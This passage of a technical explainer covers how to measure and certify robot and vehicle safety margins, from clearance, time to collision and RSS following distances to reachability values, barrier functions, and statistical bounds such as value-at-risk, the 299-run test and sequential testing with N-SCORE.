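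Random noise also affects a minimum more than a mean. Suppose that each clearance reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. For the motionless robot in D, with the person also standing still, the mean of 301 readings would be almost exactly right. The minimum would typically be about 6 cm too low, because it is the reading with the largest negative error. Smoothing the readings reduces this bias but can also remove a real, brief approach. An evaluator can instead estimate the bias by recording a stationary robot and person at a known distance.

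A measured margin should therefore come with an estimate of its error. If the total error could be as large as 0.05 m, A's +0.60 m is a clear pass and C's −0.15 m is a clear violation, but B's +0.02 m could be either.

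## Margins that account for speed, braking and control

Suppose a robot is 0.8 m from a wall and moving straight towards it at 2 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Its clearance is positive, and at its present speed it would reach the wall in 0.8/2 = 0.4 s. But to stop from speed v with maximum braking b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b), which is 1.0 m here. Its braking margin is therefore

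clearance − stopping distance = 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 m

and it will hit the wall even if it brakes at once. It will still be moving at √(2 × 2 × 0.2) = 0.9 m/s on impact, because it needed another 0.2 m to lose that speed.

Clearance depends only on where the robot is, while the braking margin also depends on what the robot can still do. Calculating margins like the braking margin requires an assumption about how everything will move next, and the measures below differ mostly in that assumption.

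### Time to collision and other traffic measures

Road-safety researchers have used forward-looking measures since the 1970s, partly in the hope that near misses predict crashes. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, review a large number of them. Five are applied here to the robot and the wall:

| Measure | Definition | Assumed motion | Robot and wall |
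|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Time until predicted contact, or infinity if there is none | Usually constant velocity | 0.4 s |
| Required deceleration | Least constant braking that avoids contact | The other party keeps its present speed or braking | 2.5 m/s² |
| Proportion of stopping distance | Distance left divided by stopping distance | Full braking from now on | 0.8 |
| Time to brake | Longest delay before braking that still avoids contact | Constant velocity, then full braking | Too late by 0.1 s |
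| Post-encroachment time | Time between one party leaving a shared area and the next entering it | None, since it uses the recorded motion | Not applicable |

The second, third and fourth measures all show that the robot can't stop in time. It would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² but can only brake at 2 m/s². Time to collision doesn't show this, because whether 0.4 s is enough depends on the speed. A robot moving towards the wall at 0.25 m/s from 0.1 m away also has a time to collision of 0.4 s, but it can stop within 2 cm.

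For a stationary obstacle, braking prevents a collision only if the time to collision is at least v/(2b). This minimum is 0.5 s for the fast robot, 0.06 s for the slow one, and 1.9 s for a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s². A fixed threshold of 1 s would flag the slow robot needlessly and flag the car too late. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises time-based measures for needing a threshold at all and for treating only vehicles on a collision course as critical.

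The second criticism matters most when one vehicle follows another. Suppose a car drives 5 m behind another, both at 30 m/s. The gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car takes 1 s to respond, the rear car hits it after about 1.1 s with a speed difference of 8 m/s. Half a second after the braking starts, the time to collision is 1 s, but the crash is only about 0.6 s away.

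Other measures account for braking that has already begun. Potential time to collision, described in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023), assumes that the front car keeps slowing at its present rate while the rear car holds its speed. It gives the correct 1.1 s as soon as the front car brakes, but it can't give a warning before then either.

Time to collision also works poorly where paths cross. Suppose the delivery robot's path crosses a person's at right angles, the robot is 4 m from the crossing point, the person is 3.5 m from it, and both move at 1 m/s. The time to collision is infinite if both are modelled as points, because they never occupy the same place at the same time, but it is 3.5 s if they are modelled as discs of radius 0.25 m. Westhofen and colleagues note that point models give infinity in many intersection scenes for this reason.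 They also list the distance of closest encounter, which is the smallest predicted distance and doesn't require contact. In this example, it is 0.35 m between the two centres, reached after 3.75 s.

Post-encroachment time needs no prediction. If the person leaves the shared area at 5.0 s and the robot enters it at 5.6 s, the post-encroachment time is 0.6 s. However, the value can be high even after a near miss. A robot that brakes hard, stops 5 cm from the person and waits 3 s before entering the area scores more than 3 s.

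Most of these measures give one value per moment, and an evaluator can take the worst value in the rollout, as with clearance. Westhofen and colleagues also describe two totals for time to collision, which are much like time in violation and depth over time. The first is the number of seconds spent below a threshold, and the second adds up how far below it the value fell. Westhofen and colleagues conclude that there is not yet a general rule for identifying the best choice.

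### A following distance that allows for sudden braking

For the two cars, an evaluator needs to know what would happen if the front car braked. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, build that question into a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. Their safe following distance allows for the following sequence:

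1. The front car brakes at up to a_front until it stops.
2. During a response time ρ, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a_acc.
3. The rear car then brakes at a_rear or more until it stops.

If the cars start at speeds v_front and v_rear, the smallest safe gap is

v_rear ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_rear + a_acc ρ)² / (2 a_rear) − v_front² / (2 a_front)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance that the front car covers. Comparing only the two stopping points is enough. The front car brakes at least as hard as the rear car, so once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

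If both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake equally hard, and the rear car takes 1 s to respond without accelerating, the braking terms cancel and the safe gap is the 30 m that the rear car covers before it brakes. The car that follows at 5 m therefore has a margin of 5 − 30 = −25 m. If it might accelerate at 3 m/s² during the response, and both cars brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap grows to 43 m.

This margin is close to an older traffic index, described in *A Diversity Analysis*, that gives the distance between two cars after both have braked to a stop, assuming a constant reaction time for the rear car. Under the 30 m assumptions, the index is also −25 m. RSS adds an obligation and a proof. When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at a_rear or more until the gap is safe again. The gap is still just large enough when it first becomes unsafe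 for this response to avoid contact, and the same argument applies each time this happens. A car that always responds this way will therefore never hit the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than a_front.

A negative RSS margin is not always the rear car's fault. If another car cuts in 5 m ahead, the margin drops to −25 m at once, but the rear car has behaved properly if it then brakes as the rule requires. An evaluator should score the braking response as well as the time spent below the safe distance.

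When two cars drive towards each other, both must respond and stop, so the distance they need between them is the sum of their stopping distances. If each travels at 15 m/s, takes 1 s to respond without accelerating, and then brakes at 8 m/s², they need 58 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the same-direction and opposite-direction rules as formal models and gives a safety theorem for each.

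### The best margin still attainable

The braking margin and the RSS distance consider only braking in a straight line, but a robot that can't stop in time may still be able to steer away. The reachability value covers every manoeuvre. It is the largest margin that any controller could guarantee to maintain from the present state onward, even under the worst disturbance. The disturbance is everything the controller doesn't choose, such as wind, a slippery floor or another driver.

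*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) writes this as a maximum over control policies and a minimum over disturbances of the worst constraint value up to a time T. In discrete time, one can calculate it backwards:

- at time T: V(x) = margin(x)
- at earlier times: V(x) = the smaller of margin(x) and the best guaranteed V at the next step

The best guaranteed value is the highest result that any control can achieve against the worst disturbance for that control. This calculation lets the disturbance react instantly to the control. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out that this advantage makes the value a conservative measure of safety.

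If the robot approaching the wall can only brake and there is no disturbance, the value is −0.2 m, the same as the braking margin. A negative value means the robot would overshoot the wall's surface by that distance. Now suppose the robot starts braking 1.1 m from the wall, on a floor that may be wet enough to reduce its braking to 1.6 m/s². On a dry floor it stops with 0.10 m to spare. On a wet floor it needs 1.25 m to stop, so its worst-case value is −0.15 m.

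The same method can include the goal. *From Space to Time* (2025) defines a reach-avoid value as the smaller of the goal margin at an arrival time the controller chooses and the worst safety margin up to that time. Like the robustness of "keep 0.5 m away until you reach the dock", this value mixes safety with progress.

### Luck and interrupted runs

When nothing outside the controller can vary, the value doesn't change the verdict on a completed rollout. Suppose that it looks ahead exactly to the end of the recording:

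1. At each state in the run, the value can't exceed the present margin, because the present counts towards the minimum.
2. It also can't be lower than the smallest margin in the rest of the run, because a controller could repeat the actions that the policy took.
3. The smallest value along the run therefore equals the smallest margin along the run.

With a disturbance, the second step fails, because the same actions might end badly if other people behaved differently. The smallest value can then be well below the smallest margin, and the difference measures luck. The robot that stopped 0.10 m from the wall has a positive margin and a negative worst-case value. It braked too late and missed the wall only because the floor was dry. Similarly, a car that follows at 5 m for an hour behind a driver who never brakes has a clean record and a value below zero throughout.

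The value also shows when a recording ended too early. If the first robot's recording ends when it is 0.8 m from the wall, the smallest clearance is 0.8 m, but a value computed over a long enough horizon is already −0.2 m. In a complete recording, the value also shows when the collision became unavoidable. This robot reached that point 1.0 m from the wall, 0.1 s before the opening snapshot.

The value assumes the best possible controller, so a positive value describes the situation rather than the policy. If the worst-case value is positive at one moment and the policy later crashes, even though the disturbance stayed within its assumed limits, a better policy could have avoided the crash.

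### Barrier functions

Engineers use similar margins to keep a system safe while it runs. A control barrier function is a margin h that the controller can always stop from running out. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, give the standard condition. At every state with h ≥ 0, some available control must satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. If α(h) is simply h per second, a margin of 0.5 m may shrink by at most 0.5 m/s, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all.

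Clearance fails this test for the robot and the wall. At 0.8 m, the clearance may shrink at no more than 0.8 m/s, but it is shrinking at 2 m/s and the brakes can't change that instantly. Changing α doesn't help, because a robot moving towards the wall will always break the condition when it is close enough. The braking margin passes because, under full braking, the clearance and the stopping distance both fall at v metres per second, so their difference stays constant.

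When a reachability value is computed without a time limit, the states where it is at least zero form the largest set in which a controller can keep the system safe. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) therefore calls the value the least conservative certificate. A hand-designed barrier function may cover only part of that set and be negative in states from which the system could still recover, so an evaluator shouldn't read every negative barrier value as an inevitable failure.

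Finding the true value or a good barrier function is difficult for complex robots. Kim and colleagues instead simulate several fallback policies from the present state and record the smallest margin in each simulation. An evaluator could do the same from every state in a log, with fallbacks such as "brake hard" and "swerve left", and keep the largest of these margins. If the model is accurate and there is no disturbance, the result can't exceed the true value over the same period, because the true value is the maximum over all policies.

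The simulated period has to be long enough, though. If the robot 0.8 m from the wall brakes fully, it is still 0.16 m away after 0.4 s, so a 0.4 s simulation gives a positive result even though the robot hits the wall at about 0.55 s. Kim and colleagues emphasise that a finite simulation doesn't establish safety after it ends. One remedy is to require each fallback to end in a state it can maintain safely, such as standing still away from traffic.

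### How accurate are computed values?

The classic method calculates the value at every point of a grid of states. It is accurate, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate the value. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, samples states and times and penalises the network wherever its output violates the equation that the true value satisfies.

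In *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) extend this method to systems with no formula for the best control and the worst disturbance. Their program finds both numerically at each sampled state. They prove that, under certain conditions, the training step can treat the two as constants, which reduces the computation needed for training without adding an error.

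On a pursuit problem with two variables, the volume of states that the network marked as unsafe differed from a grid solution by only 0.11%. On a collision-avoidance problem with six variables, the network's unsafe region also closely matched a grid solution. That grid needed only three variables, because only the relative position and heading of the two vehicles matter. For three other problems, Li and colleagues instead ran rollouts from 2,048 random starting states and checked the outcomes against the predictions:

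| Problem | Variables | Predicted safe: correct | Predicted unsafe: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pursuits at once | 10 | 99.1% | 94.7% |
| Twenty-five pursuits at once | 50 | 96.4% | 85.4% |
| Drone that must reach a target in wind | 6 | 90.8% | 94.5% |

The drone is "safe" if it reaches the target without hitting the ground or tilting too far. The network predicted success from 922 states, but the drone crashed from 71 of them, or 7.7%. Of these crashes, 44 came from the 97 states with predicted values within 0.05 of zero, and 27 came from the other 825, a crash rate of 3.3%. Excluding states with values near zero therefore removes more than half of the crashes, but a 3.3% error rate is still far too large to certify a drone.

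These rollouts also took their controls and worst-case disturbances from the learned value. If the network doesn't account for a particularly harmful gust of wind, the test probably won't include it either. The percentages therefore measure whether the network is consistent with itself, and the true error could be larger. Testing the network against disturbances found by an independent search would be more convincing.

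Reinforcement learning can estimate values without a model of the system, but a learned "reachability value" may not describe the worst case. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that most of the work it covers either has no disturbance or samples one at random. In the example of the dry and wet floors, a value trained on random samples would depend on how often the floor was wet. The survey also defines the cost as nonnegative, so every safe state has a value of zero, as with the depth of a violation.

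A robot that relies on cameras also has to estimate its state before it can look up the value, and errors in that estimate can be significant. Li and colleagues cite work by Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2026) that extends reachability-based checks to controllers that act on perception when the true state is uncertain. If the robot facing the wall is moving at 2.1 m/s but estimates its speed at 2.0 m/s, it needs 0.10 m more to stop than it calculated. An error of 0.1 m in its estimated distance from the wall could reduce the margin by the same amount again.

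### Testing the model behind a margin

Every margin in this section relies on a model of how the system moves. Trakas and colleagues, whose safety filters slowed a robot in a maze, also developed a way to test such a model during operation. Their "robustness margin" is an allowance for model error, not a distance to failure. At each step, they check whether the barrier value fell below its prediction by more than this allowance.

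The test tries to reject the hypothesis that the chance of an excessive shortfall is at least 10% at every step. It uses an e-value, a number that measures the evidence against a hypothesis and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. In their example, the evidence starts at 1 and changes after each step:

- if the shortfall stayed within the allowance, multiply by 1.05
- if it exceeded the allowance, multiply by 0.55

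The test certifies the allowance once the evidence reaches 20, which takes 62 good steps in a row, since 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. A single bad step raises the number of good steps needed to 74. If the hypothesis is true, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often someone checks it. The steps don't have to be independent, which is useful because each of a robot's states depends on the previous one.

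The certificate shows only that the risk was below 10% at some step in the past, so Trakas and colleagues have to assume a limit on how much the risk can rise afterwards. A risk of 10% per step would also allow an average of 30 excessive shortfalls in a 300-step rollout. Assurance about whole rollouts would require a much stricter limit and far more data.

### When the worst case rules out ordinary driving

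A more basic objection is that ordinary driving counts as unsafe under worst-case values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway. No action can guarantee its safety if any of the others might swerve or brake without limit. They argue that a car could avoid this situation only by staying in the car park. If nearly every car on a busy road gets a negative score, the score can't help an evaluator choose between them.

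RSS assumes that the front car won't brake harder than a limit, a_front. If a_front and the rear car's braking are both 8 m/s², the safe gap at 30 m/s is 30 m. If a_front were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap would grow to 86 m. A lower limit lets traffic flow but weakens the guarantee. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², it stops in 45 m. A rear car following at the approved 30 m then has 75 m to stop but needs 86 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set these limits because the limits determine what each driver may assume about the others.

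This answers the objection, but a positive value now means only that the system can stay safe if others keep within the stated limits. A negative value means that it can't guarantee safety, though a crash may still be unlikely. RSS also aims to prevent a car from causing accidents, not from being involved in them, so an evaluator who cares about injuries must still count every collision.

The delivery robot needs a different definition of failure as well. A person who walks faster than the robot can always catch it, so no clearance can rule out contact. The evaluator could count contact as a failure only if the robot is still moving. Suppose the robot heads straight for the person at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² without delay. It then stops in 0.5 s and 0.25 m, and the clearance must also cover the distance that the person walks in that time. Applying this cautious assumption at the closest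 point of each successful run gives:

| Person's greatest speed towards the robot | Clearance needed | Margin in A | Margin in B | Margin in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.25 m | +0.85 m | +0.27 m | +0.10 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.50 m | +0.60 m | +0.02 m | −0.15 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.00 m | +0.10 m | −0.48 m | −0.65 m |

The margins in the middle row match the 0.5 m rule, so for this robot, using the rule amounts to assuming that people approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. If they might approach at a brisk walk of 1.5 m/s, only A passes.

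The same calculation gives the time at which the collision in E became unavoidable. The gap was closing at 1.25 m/s, for example with the robot moving at 1 m/s and the person at 0.25 m/s. In that case, the robot needed a gap of at least 0.375 m to stop before contact, and the gap fell below that at 5.7 s. The robot had broken the 0.5 m rule at 5.6 s, so it had 0.1 s after that to start braking.

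## What margins show that pass or fail counts do not

A margin takes more work to measure than a safe/unsafe label, so an evaluator needs to know what it adds. Suppose two policies for the delivery robot, P and Q, have normally distributed (bell-curve) margins to the 0.5 m rule. P's margins have a mean of 0.60 m and a standard deviation of 0.20 m, and Q's have a mean of 0.20 m and a standard deviation of 0.10 m. A run breaks the rule when its margin is below zero. Zero is three standard deviations below P's mean, so P breaks the rule in 0.135% of runs. It is only two standard deviations below Q's mean, so Q breaks the rule in 2.28% of runs, about 17 times as often.

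If an evaluator runs each policy 20 times, the chance that neither breaks the rule is

0.99865²⁰ × 0.97725²⁰ = 0.97 × 0.63 = 0.61

In about 61% of such tests, then, the two policies get identical labels, with all 20 runs of each marked safe. The mean margins from those same runs differ by about 0.40 m. The standard error of that difference is √(0.20²/20 + 0.10²/20) = 0.05 m, so the means are eight standard errors apart.

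That gap shows that P keeps more distance on average, but not that it breaks the rule less often. If margins are normally distributed, the violation rate depends on their mean divided by their standard deviation, which is 3 for P and 2 for Q. After 20 runs of each policy, estimates of these ratios differ by only about 1.5 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in violation rates, an evaluator needs roughly 50 runs of each policy with margins, or 320 with pass or fail labels. The lower figure depends on the normal distribution, because the evaluator is extrapolating to violations from runs that mostly contain none.

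### The largest average margin can belong to the worst policy

A third policy, R, usually gives people a very wide berth but sometimes reacts late. Its margins have a mean of 1.00 m and a standard deviation of 0.60 m:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 0.60 m | 0.20 m | 1.00 m |
| Runs that break the rule | 0.1% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Margin that 99% of runs reach | +0.13 m | −0.03 m | −0.40 m |
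| Mean margin in the worst 1% of runs | +0.07 m | −0.07 m | −0.48 m |

The last row counts any value below −0.50 m as −0.50 m, because at that point the robot has touched the person. R touches the person in about 0.6% of runs. Its violations are also deeper, averaging 22 cm, compared with 4 cm for Q.

R has the largest mean margin but also the most violations. After 20 runs of each policy, R's mean would typically exceed P's by 2.8 standard errors, and more runs would make an evaluator who compares means more confident in the wrong policy. The two bottom rows rank the policies correctly, so a safety evaluation should report a low quantile of the margins as well as their mean.

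### Testing a different limit

A label records the verdict for one limit. If a building manager later asks for 0.6 m of clearance, an evaluator with only labels has to repeat the test, while one with margins can count again:

| Required clearance | P breaks it | Q breaks it | R breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.02% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 m | 0.1% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.6 m | 0.6% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
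| 0.7 m | 2.3% | 50.0% | 9.1% |

Q is safer than R under the 0.5 m rule but breaks a 0.6 m rule more than twice as often. Q's margins cluster near 0.2 m, so a small change in the limit affects many runs. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots such results as a curve showing the guaranteed minimum share of tasks that reach each performance threshold. The curve falls steeply where many results lie close together.

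*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) compares policies using the whole distribution of results. One policy is preferable only if, at every threshold, it has no more results below that threshold than the other. By this strict rule, neither P nor Q is preferable, because P has fewer runs than Q below every clearance from 0.3 m upwards but more below smaller clearances, where the rates are under 1 in 30,000. An evaluator who doesn't trust a bell curve that far into the tail could reasonably compare the policies only at the clearance limits that matter.

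A guarantee for every threshold at once also needs more data than a guarantee for one. A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, limits how far an observed distribution can be from the true one. With n runs and a permitted error rate δ, the true share of runs below any threshold exceeds the observed share by at most

ε = √(−ln δ / 2n)

For 40 runs and δ = 0.05, ε is 19 percentage points. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues use an exact version of the bound, which is slightly tighter. They tested it on five simulated robot-arm tasks after changing colours in the scene, with 100 separate batches of 40 runs for each task. The guarantee held in 91% to 97% of batches across the tasks, against a target of 95%. The uncorrected distribution from 40 runs was too optimistic about half the time.

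### Value-at-risk and the worst of 299 runs

For a single quantile, an evaluator can do much better. Value-at-risk, a measure that investors also use, is a quantile of a cost. For the constraint function g, which is minus the margin, it is

VaR_τ(g) = the smallest y for which at least a share τ of runs have g ≤ y

P has a VaR₀.₉₉ of −0.13 m, meaning that 99% of its runs have a margin of at least 0.13 m. Value-at-risk ignores how bad the remaining 1% are. Conditional value-at-risk, the measure behind tail constraints, averages over them:

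CVaR_τ(g) = 1/(1 − τ) × the integral of VaR_γ(g) from γ = τ to γ = 1

With the sign reversed, these are the two bottom rows of the table for P, Q and R. There they come from known distributions, but an evaluator has only a sample. Vincent and colleagues give an upper bound on VaR that works for any distribution, provided that the runs are independent and come from the same conditions:

1. Sort the n values of g from smallest to largest.
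2. Each run has a chance of at most τ of falling below the true VaR.
3. The kth value is therefore too low only if k or more runs fall below the true VaR. The binomial distribution limits how likely that is.
4. Use the smallest k for which this probability is at most δ.

If k = n, the bound is the worst run. It's too low only if all n runs fall below the true VaR, which has a probability of at most τⁿ. Setting τⁿ ≤ δ gives the smallest number of runs that can support a claim:

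n ≥ ln δ / ln τ

An evaluator needs 29 runs to claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of a policy's runs have a margin no smaller than the smallest one observed. The same claim about 95% of runs needs 59 runs, 99% needs 299 and 99.9% needs 2,995. For example, if the smallest margin in 299 runs is +0.08 m, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs have a margin of 0.08 m or more. At this confidence level, the method produces a false claim in at most 5% of tests.

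With the minimum of 299 runs, a single violation fails the test. P satisfies the 0.5 m rule in 99.87% of runs but would still fail a third of the time. With 473 runs, the second-worst run becomes the bound, so the test tolerates one violation and P passes 87% of the time.

CVaR is harder to bound. A rare outcome that never appears in the sample could be bad enough to move the average by any amount, so the evaluator must know the worst possible value. For the delivery robot, it is g = 0.5 m, at contact. Vincent and colleagues then use

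[ε × worst value + (k/n − ε − τ) × g₍ₖ₎ + (g₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + g₍ₙ₎)/n] / (1 − τ)

where g₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest value, k is the smallest index with k/n ≥ τ + ε, and ε is the DKW allowance. In effect, the formula assumes that a share ε of all runs ended in the worst way. With 1,000 runs of P, that share is 3.9%. P's true mean margin over its worst 10% of runs is +0.25 m, but the bound would typically be about −0.07 m. For the worst 1%, the formula needs 14,979 runs before it gives anything better than the worst possible value. In tests on simulated robots with 100 runs per bound, Vincent and colleagues also found the CVaR bound somewhat loose and the VaR bound quite tight.

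The DKW inequality can also bound VaR, but a 99% quantile would again need 14,979 runs, compared with 299 for the sorting method. *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (2026) applies the inequality separately to each constraint at each moment of a planned path, then takes the worst result. It divides the permitted error among these bounds so that they all hold together. With one constraint and 300 moments, a 99% quantile at 95% confidence would take more than 40,000 samples. An evaluator who reduces each run to its smallest margin has only one number per run and doesn't need to divide the error.

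### Why labels need the same 299 runs

Margins distinguished P from Q after 20 runs, but they don't reduce the number of runs needed for a safety certificate without assumptions about the distribution.

Suppose an evaluator wants to certify that at least 99% of runs satisfy the 0.5 m rule. An evaluator with labels counts violations and finds the highest violation rate consistent with the count. After 299 runs without a violation, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/299) = 0.997%, just under the permitted 1%. After 298 runs, it is just over. An evaluator with margins checks whether the worst of 299 margins is at least zero, which is true exactly when no run broke the rule, so the two tests always give the same result. They also agree in larger samples, because checking whether the kth value of g is at most zero amounts to counting violations. Vincent and colleagues present them as equivalent tests of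 the same constraint, with the same minimum number of runs.

Margin sizes can't help because safe runs may give no information about unsafe ones. Suppose that in 98% of runs, a fourth policy has margins around 0.60 m with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. In the other 2%, its cameras fail to detect the person and it hits them. A set of 20 runs has a 67% chance of containing no collision, in which case its margins will look better than P's.

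An evaluator who assumes that margins are normally distributed could certify this policy. Under that assumption, 20 runs are enough for the 99% claim if the mean margin is at least 3.3 sample standard deviations above zero, and here it would be about six. But the policy breaks the rule in 2% of runs, so the test would wrongly certify it about two times in three instead of one in twenty. The assumption reduces the test from 299 runs to 20 by ruling out the kind of fault the evaluator needs to find.

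Trakas and colleagues' motion-model test also discards the size of each margin. With the largest adjustment to the evidence that their method permits, the test would need 29 good steps in a row to reject a 10% risk, instead of 62. A simple count also needs 29. With that adjustment, however, a single bad step would permanently reduce the evidence to zero.

Margins also show how safe the runs are. Pass or fail labels might show that 99% of runs keep at least 0.5 m, while margins from the same runs might show that 99% keep at least 0.58 m. An evaluator with only labels could have tested a 0.58 m limit, but would have had to choose it before seeing the results. The worst margin gives the strictest limit that the data support, at the same 95% confidence.

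Margins also give more information than pass or fail counts when a policy fails the test. Q would almost certainly fail a 299-run test, typically with a worst margin of about −0.08 m. The evaluator could still claim that 99% of Q's runs keep a distance of at least 0.42 m, which might be acceptable in a building with a less strict rule. R would also fail, but it would hit someone at least once in 84% of such tests.

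### When the simulator differs from reality

Few developers can run a physical robot past people 299 times for every new version, so most of these runs take place in simulation, and the certificate describes the simulated robot. Vincent and colleagues work out what happens when the simulated and physical robots differ, using α for the largest amount by which the simulator overstates the share of runs that satisfy any given limit. If the simulator puts 99.8% of runs above 0.5 m of clearance and the true share is 99.3%, α is at least 0.005.

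In the 299-run test, even a small α greatly raises the chance of a false claim, from 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, to (0.99 + α)²⁹⁹. If α is 0.005, the chance is 22% and the real confidence is 78%. If α is 0.01, the chance is 100% and the real confidence is zero.

To compensate, the evaluator can test for a stricter quantile in simulation. If α is at most 0.005, showing that 99.5% of simulated runs are safe is enough to claim 99% in reality. This takes 598 runs, which is easy to do in simulation. If α could be 0.01 or more, no number of simulated runs can support the claim. Vincent and colleagues ran experiments in which they changed how much the robot's starting state varied, and found that the real confidence never fell below what their formula guaranteed.

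The method is sound once α is known, but α is hard to find, as they acknowledge. If a policy never breaks the rule in simulation, showing that its real violation rate is at most 0.5% takes 598 real runs without a violation. That is twice as many as it would take to certify the 99% claim directly on the real robot. Simulated and physical violation rates were almost uncorrelated in the robot-arm comparison described earlier, which is a reason not to assume that α is small.

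Choosing among several policies also weakens the guarantee, because the policy with the best bound may have had lucky runs. If each of m bounds holds with 95% confidence, the best of them is guaranteed only with confidence 0.95ᵐ, which is 36% for 20 policies. To restore 95%, each bound needs an error rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/m). Certifying the best of P, Q and R would then take at least 406 runs of each policy, and certifying the best of 20 policies would take at least 594 runs of each.

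Vincent and colleagues tested this correction with 20 plans for turning an egg in a simulated robot hand, using 30 runs per plan and a permitted error rate of 20%. The uncorrected bound on the chosen plan exceeded that error rate, but the corrected bound stayed within it.

### Stopping a comparison early

All these tests fix the number of runs in advance. An evaluator who keeps running until the results look good will eventually see a lucky streak, and Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues warn that stopping this way invalidates their bounds. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, a test that lets an evaluator check the results after every run. It compares the average scores of an old and a new policy and works with any score between 0 and 1.

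N-SCORE multiplies up its evidence, X, as the motion-model test does, but updates it after each pair of runs, one per policy:

new X = old X × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

As before, X starts at 1 and the evaluator stops if X reaches 20, which leaves at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better. The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1. A larger ξ makes X grow faster when the new policy is ahead and shrink faster when it is behind. N-SCORE sets ξ from earlier scores only, so a poor choice can slow the test but can't raise the chance of a wrong declaration above 5%.

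Partial credit for a task can speed up this test. Suppose both policies fail, but the new one completes 80% of the task and the old one 40%. With ξ = 0.5, each such pair multiplies X by 1.2, and 17 of them would be enough to reach a conclusion. With pass/fail scores, both policies get zero and X stays the same.

Snyder and colleagues evaluated N-SCORE on existing data from more than 4,500 runs on physical robots and 2,000 in simulation. One comparison asked whether a robot-arm policy with broad prior training outperformed one trained from scratch on a single task. They counted the runs needed across five simulated and five physical tasks:

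| Test | Score | Simulated runs | Physical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | Either | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, a sequential test | Pass/fail | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE | Task progress | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, an older sequential test | Task progress | 604 | 260 |

In simulation, N-SCORE used 70% fewer runs than the fixed-size test and 53% fewer than STEP. The paper's headline reductions of up to 70% and 50% come from these results. On physical robots, where runs are expensive, the reductions were smaller, at 43% and 24%. The reduction relative to fixed-size testing also depends on the original number of runs, and Snyder and colleagues call their choice of 50 physical runs per policy and task arbitrary.

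WSR did about as well as N-SCORE on these tasks, so the saving over STEP came from scoring progress rather than from the new test. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage in harder comparisons. On data from many laboratories, it distinguished four policies in 1,419 runs, while WSR used 1,881 runs and still couldn't distinguish two of them.

These results concern task progress, not safety margins. An evaluator could rescale clearances to lie between 0 and 1 and use the same test, but the test compares means. It would probably rank R above P, and its 5% error guarantee would hold because R's mean margin is larger.

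Capping the score can correct this. If every clearance above 0.6 m counts as 0.6 m, the mean margins to the 0.5 m rule become about 0.100 m for P, 0.092 m for Q and 0.084 m for R, which is the right order. But these means differ by less than 2 cm, and most pairs of runs by P and R get identical scores and add no evidence, so the test would take much longer than one on uncapped margins. A cap at 0.8 m would leave larger differences, but it would rank R above Q, even though R breaks the 0.5 m rule twice as often.

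## Estimating rare failures from near misses

A company that runs thousands of delivery robots might want fewer than one collision in 100,000 runs. To show this with 95% confidence by counting alone, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs without a collision. Near misses happen far more often, so researchers try to estimate the failure rate from them instead. The argument for doing so has three premises:

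1. The margin reaches zero exactly when a failure happens.
2. Near misses and failures have the same causes, so a failure is a near miss that went slightly further.
3. The distribution of margins continues smoothly from the near misses down to zero.

Three methods build on these premises. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the near misses and extends it to zero margin. Splitting and the reliability index instead use a simulator or a model of what can vary between runs. In the examples below, failure means contact, so the margin is the clearance.

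### Fitting the tail of the smallest margins

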